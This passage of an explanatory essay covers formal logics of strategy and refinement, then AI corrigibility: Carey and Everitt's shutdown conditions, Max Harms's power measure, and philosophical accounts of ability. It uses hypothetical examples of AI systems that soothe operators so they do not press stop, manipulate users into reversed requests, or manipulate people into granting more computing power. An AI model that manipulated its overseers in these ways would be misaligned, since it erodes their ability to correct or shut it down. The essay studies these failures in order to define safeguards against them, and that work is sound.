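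In the new logic, we can require that for every path π, the scheduler has a strategy that produces the same outputs as π whatever secret numbers arrive. The system fails this requirement. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that any system that meets their strategic condition also satisfies generalized noninterference, so their condition is stronger than the old one.

The logic can also express how much of another path a player sees. In "for every π, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′", the path π is complete before the players in A begin, so their strategies may use all of it, even its later steps. If we put square brackets around the two quantifiers, the players build both paths at the same time, and their strategies can use only the part of π that exists so far. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that the bracketed formula implies the unbracketed one. The converse fails in general, as the example of the player who needed prophecies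 shows. We therefore need the brackets to describe someone who reacts to another run as it happens.

*On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) presents a further version of the logic, which can express that one group of players can reach a goal sooner than another and can require several players to follow the same strategy. We could use it to ask whether an operator in the control room can force a halt sooner than a remote one, or whether two operators can rely on the same written procedure. ATL can't compare how soon the two operators can force a halt, because it considers one path at a time.

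For finite-state systems, a computer can in principle check every formula of HyperATL*, but each quantifier for a group that includes some players and excludes others can add two exponentials to the complexity, compared with one for each switch of quantifiers in HyperLTL. We might also want to ask whether the operator has a strategy whose outcomes *together* satisfy a hyperproperty, for example that they never reveal a secret. The trace set determines the answer to this too, because O(σ) depends only on T and σ. But Beutner and Finkbeiner point out that no algorithm can check every formula of a logic that expresses such claims.

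### May a builder make the flaky machine deaf?

So far, the machines have been finished products, but a design often leaves choices to the builder. Computer scientists call settling those choices refinement. In its simplest form, an implementation with trace set T′ refines a design with trace set T if T′ ⊆ T, meaning the implementation does nothing the design forbids.

Suppose the flaky machine is a design, and "each stop may be heeded or ignored" lets the builder do either. She may build the reliable machine, which heeds every "stop", or a deaf machine, which ignores every "stop". The deaf machine is a correct implementation because it adds no traces to the design's. But it can never halt, whereas the design could always reach a halt from its running state. The counterfactual reading fails too, because no trace of the deaf machine contains a halt.

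A response guarantee would have survived, because removing traces can't make a trace property false.

Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about secrecy. Their system chooses internally whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Someone who sees a 1 can't be certain what the secret bit is, because the system can output 0 or 1 whatever the bit is. An implementation may always output the secret bit, which removes traces and adds none but reveals the secret every time.

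Refinement always preserves a hyperproperty exactly when the hyperproperty is subset-closed. A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a trace set satisfies it, every subset of that set does too. Every trace property is subset-closed when treated as a hyperproperty. So is observational determinism, because if no two traces conflict, removing some of them can't create a conflict. Generalized noninterference isn't, because the builder may remove a trace required to satisfy the condition.

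The operator's power to guarantee a trace property from the visible history is also subset-closed. If her strategy σ guarantees P on T, and T′ ⊆ T, then every trace in T′ that obeys σ is also in T and so lies in P. She can therefore use the same strategy on the finished machine as on the design. Alur and colleagues note a similar advantage of ATL when engineers combine components. If a component can force an outcome by itself, it can still do so as part of a larger system, whereas an outcome that is merely possible for the component may become impossible.

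This argument assumes that the finished machine still accepts every press. Refinement by trace subsets doesn't ensure that, because the builder could implement the reliable machine with the "stop" button disconnected. Response would then hold vacuously, since no press could occur. *Alternating Refinement Relations* addresses this kind of problem with a test of whether an implementation refines some components without constraining the others. Under Janssen and colleagues' rule for inputs and outputs, an implementation may produce only outputs that the design allows and may refuse only inputs that the design may refuse. The disconnected machine breaks this rule because it refuses "stop", which the reliable machine never does. The deaf machine is still an acceptable version of the flaky one, so the rule ensures that presses are accepted but not that they have any effect.

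An engineer who relies on seeing the mode can also lose her guarantee of a stop if a builder replaces the early machine with the late one. A builder who compares only traces may do this, because the two machines have the same traces. Her strategy would still work if the builder only removed some of the early machine's internal choices, for example by always making "left" the live button.

| Claim about the design | Does it survive refinement by trace subsets? |
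|---|---|
| Possibility | No: a builder may make the flaky machine deaf |
| Counterfactual | No, for the same reason |
| Response | Yes |
| Guarantee from the visible history | Yes, if the finished machine accepts every press |
| Guarantee that uses hidden state | Not always: the late machine may replace the early one |

A specification for a machine that people can stop should therefore require the availability and obedience checks, not just possibility. Under Janssen and colleagues' rule, every correct implementation then passes both.

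## What if the human's choice is itself part of the model?

So far we have treated the human as a free input, which means that she may press either button at each step and nothing in the model determines which. But a person who oversees a real machine has habits, instructions and information, and some of that information may come from the machine. We can include her in the model by replacing the free input with a rule for which button she presses. The trace set then shrinks to the runs that the rule allows, and some claims about what she could have done are no longer true.

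### A human who waits for a warning

Suppose the reliable machine also has an amber warning light, which comes on only at step 3, and only if the machine is still running. The operator presses "stop" when she sees the amber light and "go" otherwise. This rule has the same form as a strategy, but earlier we asked which strategies were open to her, and here we assume she follows this one.

With the human as a free input, the machine has eight traces of three steps. Only one of them obeys her rule, and it continues like this:

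| Step | Lamp | Amber light | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | go |
| 2 | on | off | go |
| 3 | on | on | stop |
| 4 and later | off | off | go |

The machine always starts in the same state, and both it and the operator are deterministic. Together they form a closed system with only one possible run, like the reliable machine with a timer.

With the human as a free input, she could have pressed "stop" at step 2, because some trace contains that press. In the closed system no trace does, so "could have pressed" refers to nothing. The counterfactual reading therefore fails at step 2, even though the machine works correctly. Possibility and response still hold, because the run always leads to a halt and the machine halts on the only "stop" she presses.

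If the amber bulb has blown, she presses "go" forever. Possibility and the counterfactual reading both fail, and response holds only vacuously, because she never presses "stop". These are the same three results as for the disconnected machine, even though this machine's "stop" button works.

Uncertainty about the bulb doesn't restore the missing option. Suppose the bulb may or may not have blown before the start, so that the closed system has two runs. At step 3, she presses "stop" in the run where the amber light is on and "go" in the run where it is off. The two runs show what she would do if she saw the warning, but in neither does she press "stop" without seeing it.

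An engineer therefore needs the free input to test the button, and an inspector also needs the operator's rule to tell whether the machine will stop in time.

### Talking the operator out of it

The operator's rule matters most when the machine can influence it. Suppose the reliable machine sends her a short message before each press, and something has gone wrong. She presses "stop" with probability 0.9 if the messages are candid, but only 0.01 if they are soothing. (These numbers are made up.) The machine obeys every press in both cases.

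When the human is a free input, all three readings hold no matter which messages the machine sends. The human can press "stop" in every state, and the machine always halts when they do.

A model that includes her rule also records how likely each trace is. At the first opportunity, she halts the machine with probability 0.9 after a candid message and 0.01 after a soothing one. If she gets ten opportunities, sees only soothing messages and decides independently each time, the chance that she ever presses "stop" is about 10 per cent. It takes 69 opportunities for that chance to pass one half.

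A halt still counts as possible in this model because a branch exists whenever its probability is above zero. The possibility reading therefore treats a 0.01 chance of halting the same as a 0.9 chance, and would fail only if the chance fell to zero and stayed there. Asking whether she will *eventually* press "stop" doesn't help either, because even at 0.01 per step she does so with probability 1 in an endless run of independent decisions. So a rule that only requires a halt to remain possible doesn't protect against persuasion that makes a halt less likely.

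We could instead forbid messages that make a "stop" less likely, but that would forbid some useful information too. Suppose the operator smells smoke and the machine truthfully tells her that it comes from a planned test. She becomes less likely to press "stop", as she should. To tell this case from manipulation, we have to compare what she does when a stop is needed with what she does when it isn't:

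| Messages | Chance of "stop" when one is needed | Chance of "stop" when none is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Soothing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Alarming | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Her choice depends on the facts only when the messages are candid. The soothing and alarming messages each make the two columns equal, so her press carries no information about whether the machine should stop.

### Setting her choice from outside

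Causal models let us keep the operator's rule and still ask what would have happened if she had broken it. In a structural causal model, a function determines each variable's value from other variables and background noise. To ask what a press would have done, we replace that press's function with a constant and leave the other functions unchanged. Researchers write this intervention as do(press = stop).

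The operator who waits for a warning never presses "stop" at step 2. If we set that one press to "stop" from outside, the machine's own functions keep the lamp off from step 3 onwards. So the machine would have halted if she had pressed "stop" at step 2, even though the closed system has no run in which she does.

The functions hold information that the closed system's trace set lacks, such as whether the "stop" button works when nobody ever presses it.

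An intervention also differs from looking only at the runs in which the operator did press "stop". Suppose a machine obeys "stop" only when it is overheating, and the operator presses "stop" only when she sees smoke, which appears only when the machine is overheating. The machine then obeys every "stop" she presses. But if we set the press to "stop" when the machine is not overheating, it keeps running, a fault we would miss if we tested only the presses she actually makes.

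### A definition of control that includes the human

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt use causal models to define when a human controls whether an AI system shuts down. They want a precise definition of corrigibility, a term from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues for systems that tolerate or assist correction and don't manipulate the people who correct them.

Their shutdown problem has five main variables, each of which can influence the ones after it:

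D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The system first makes a decision D₁, such as what to tell the human. The human then makes a request H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. The system then makes a second decision D₂. S = 0 means that the system shuts down, and U is the human's utility, with 0 as neutral. D₂ and S are separate because the system may have started other programs that keep running after it decides to stop, or the human may turn it off whatever it decides.

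Here H has its own function, which depends on what the human has seen, so it isn't a free input. The human need not be rational. Carey and Everitt then define three conditions. U with the subscript S=0 stands for the utility the human would get if an intervention forced a shutdown.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If we set the request to "shut down" from outside, the system is certain to shut down.
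- Vigilance: whenever E[U | what she knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what she knows], H = 0. She asks for a shutdown whenever her information makes continuing worse on average.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down never leaves her below the neutral level on average.

A system is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, cautious and certain to leave the human vigilant. Without the caution requirement, a system could meet the other two conditions and still make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never want to shut it down.

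Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable system gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. In any state of knowledge where continuing is worse than a shutdown, she asks for one and the system obeys, so she gets exactly the utility of a shutdown. In every other state, continuing is at least as good. Averaged over these states, her expected utility is at least that of always shutting down, which is at least 0 by the caution condition.

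Our machine that sends soothing messages is obedient but fails vigilance. If the operator loses 10 units when the machine continues and nothing when it halts, she loses 9.9 units on average at the first opportunity. The machine that sends candid messages also fails vigilance, because she still misses one needed stop in ten, and she loses 1 unit on average. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that requiring certainty is strict, but they don't specify how close to certainty is enough.

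They also show that removing a system's reason to resist shutdown may not prevent manipulation. One proposed method, utility indifference, adjusts the system's rewards so that it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding a shutdown request. In their example, the system obeys every request but still manipulates the human, because doing so raises its reward in the cases where no request comes. The human then sometimes fails to request a shutdown she wants, and her expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the system had shut down.

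### Would it still obey if she changed her mind?

A system might serve the human well without being under her control. Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever that would be better for her, whether or not she asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she asks. She gets the outcome she wanted, so the chatbot is shutdown aligned.

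But suppose we change her values so that she wants the chatbot to do as she says. It still does the opposite, and her expected utility falls to −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown. Carey and Everitt call such a system obstructive. A non-obstructive system does at least as well as a shutdown under every change on a given list of changes to the human's values and behaviour.

Their main theorem concerns changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human stays vigilant in every situation where she was vigilant before. A system is non-obstructive under all of these changes exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. One half of the proof follows the argument about expected utility above. For the other half, suppose that the system would disobey a request in some situation where she never makes one. We can change her behaviour so that she makes the request there, and change her values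 so that she strongly disvalues being ignored. The system then does worse than a shutdown.

This is why obedience needs an intervention. A weaker version, which resembles our response reading, requires the system to obey only the requests that actually occur. A system could satisfy this version vacuously by preventing all requests.

Shutdown instructability describes a system together with a particular human, so the same chatbot might qualify with an alert user but not with a tired one. The definition also allows some kinds of manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human has no reason to shut this system down as long as the benefits outweigh the harm.

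Vigilance and caution are also hard to check because they depend on the human's true utility function. If engineers knew that function, they could build a system to maximise it directly and would need instructions much less. The definitions therefore state a goal without giving a practical way to reach it. To get closer, Carey and Everitt suggest using AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, tools that detect lies, and training that favours small or reversible effects.

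### What does it take to choose freely?

Max Harms, who works on AI safety, proposes the broader condition that a corrigible agent should empower its principal, the person it answers to, to fix its flaws *freely*. He includes "freely" to rule out an agent that formally obeys her while controlling her, openly or in secret. Under this definition, a machine that sends only true messages may still fail, because it can choose which truths to draw her attention to.

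Harms tried to measure this kind of power. He proposed that a person has power when the world responds to her actions and her actions express her values. If an agent forces Alice to order pizza regardless of what she would prefer, she has no power. She also has none if her servants read her body language and bring her favourite dish whatever she orders, even though she always gets what she wants.

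The operator who reads soothing messages loses power in a similar way, because her choice no longer expresses what she values.

About a year later, Harms withdrew the formula. In a simplified version, let f(w, a) be the outcome that the agent brings about when the human's real values are w and her action expresses the values a. The formula gives the agent the average, over randomly chosen v and w, of

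v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w)).

The first term rewards the agent for satisfying the values that the human's action expresses. The second term, which was meant as a baseline, is subtracted and covers the cases where her action expresses her real values. The agent can therefore raise its score by making those cases as bad as possible by the standards of most other values. People's actions usually do express their real values, so an actual agent would usually face these cases, and maximising this measure of human power would give it a reason to ruin the world.

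Harms had already found a separate problem with his measure of manipulation. It penalised any change to a person's values, so it would discourage an agent from teaching her philosophy. He still considers corrigibility a promising target, but now regards the mathematics mainly as a warning. Others may find a better formula, but for now "freely" seems to describe a real requirement that nobody has defined well enough to test.

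### Could she have chosen to press?

We can use an intervention to work out what would have happened if the operator had pressed the button, but not whether the operator could have pressed it. Philosophers have argued about this distinction for more than a century.

G. E. Moore pointed out in 1912 that we constantly distinguish things that could have happened but didn't from things that couldn't have happened. He did not walk a mile in twenty minutes or run two miles in five that morning, but he could have done the first. Moore suggested that "I could have" often just means "I would have, if I had chosen to". This can be true even if everything has a cause, because it is only a claim about what would have followed from a different choice.

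Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a version in which a person has the ability to do something exactly when she would do it if she tried. Some philosophers have used "might" instead of "would". The difference matters for our flaky machine, because the operator might halt it if she tried, but we can't say that she would.

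Like the conditional analysis, Carey and Everitt's obedience condition sets the human's choice and checks the result. So under that analysis, an operator with an obedient machine could have stopped it, however soothing the messages were.

Chisholm objected in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) that the conditional can be true of someone who had no alternative. A person may be unable to choose to act differently, even if she would have acted differently had she chosen to. Keith Lehrer gave a well-known kind of example in 1968. Someone has such a strong phobia of red sweets that she can't try to take one. The sweets are within reach, so she would succeed if she tried. The conditional is true, yet it seems wrong to say that she can take one.

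If the "stop" button is red, an operator with a similar phobia is in the same position. The machine passes both the availability and obedience checks, but she can't use the button. A machine whose messages caused such a phobia would still pass.

Moore anticipated the question of whether a person could have chosen differently, and he gave two answers. The first applies his analysis again: the operator could have chosen to press "stop" if making an effort to choose it would have led her to choose it. This may lead to an infinite regress, because we can then ask whether she could have made the effort. But it does suggest practical steps for an operator who knows that the machine's messages affect her. She might write down in advance when she will press "stop", or ask a colleague to check her decisions.

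Moore's second answer was that a choice is possible in another sense if nobody can know for certain beforehand that the operator won't make it. But not knowing what she will choose doesn't show that the choice is open to her, just as not knowing the flaky-or-deaf machine's mode doesn't show that it can still halt. Moore remained unsure whether either answer was enough for free will.

We could also restrict the analysis to attempts that are available to her. That handles the phobia case, but an attempt is available only if she is able to make it, so we would be explaining ability in terms of itself.

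More recent defenders, the new dispositionalists, treat an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries, much as a fragile glass is disposed to break when struck. An operator may have the disposition without ever showing it, like a glass that nobody has struck. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this theory inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems. The phobia seems likely to be one of them, since a disposition to succeed when trying doesn't help someone who can't try.

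Part of the disagreement may come from using one word for several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she has a racket and a ball and nothing prevents her from serving. An operator whose "stop" button is under a locked cover keeps the general ability to press it but loses the specific one. The phobic operator has the button within reach, but her phobia stops her from pressing it. An engineer can find the locked cover by inspecting the machine, but finding the phobia requires a model of the operator.

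### When the branches belong to the world

*Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes how this debate bears on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. New dispositionalist compatibilists hold that determinism leaves our ability to act otherwise intact, because that ability concerns what we would have done if things had been different. Incompatibilists tend to reject this analysis, asking instead whether a person could have acted otherwise with things just as they were.

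Branching-time metaphysics, which grew out of Arthur Prior's work on the logic of time, makes that demand precise. It describes the world itself as a tree of moments. A history is a complete path through the tree, and something is possible at a moment if it happens on at least one history through that moment. The operator could have pressed "stop" at noon if some history shares our past up to noon and then contains the press. Nuel Belnap and others added agents' choices. A choice narrows the histories but may not select a single one, just as pressing "stop" on the flaky machine leaves open whether it halts.

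The definition resembles our possibility reading, but its branches mean something different. In a model of a machine, we draw a branch for each possible press because we have decided not to specify which button the person presses. In branching-time metaphysics, a branch exists only if events could actually go that way. If determinism is true, the world's tree is a single line, and on this definition nobody could ever have pressed a different button. Moore's conditional may still be true in that case, and the engineer's model may still branch at every step.

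On this view, the phobic operator has no branch that contains a "stop", so she couldn't have pressed it, which agrees with Chisholm and Lehrer. But the operator who reads the soothing messages still has such a branch, provided her 1 per cent chance is a real chance and doesn't just reflect our ignorance of what she will do. She could have stopped the machine, in the strictest sense the metaphysics offers, yet the messages made it very unlikely that she would.
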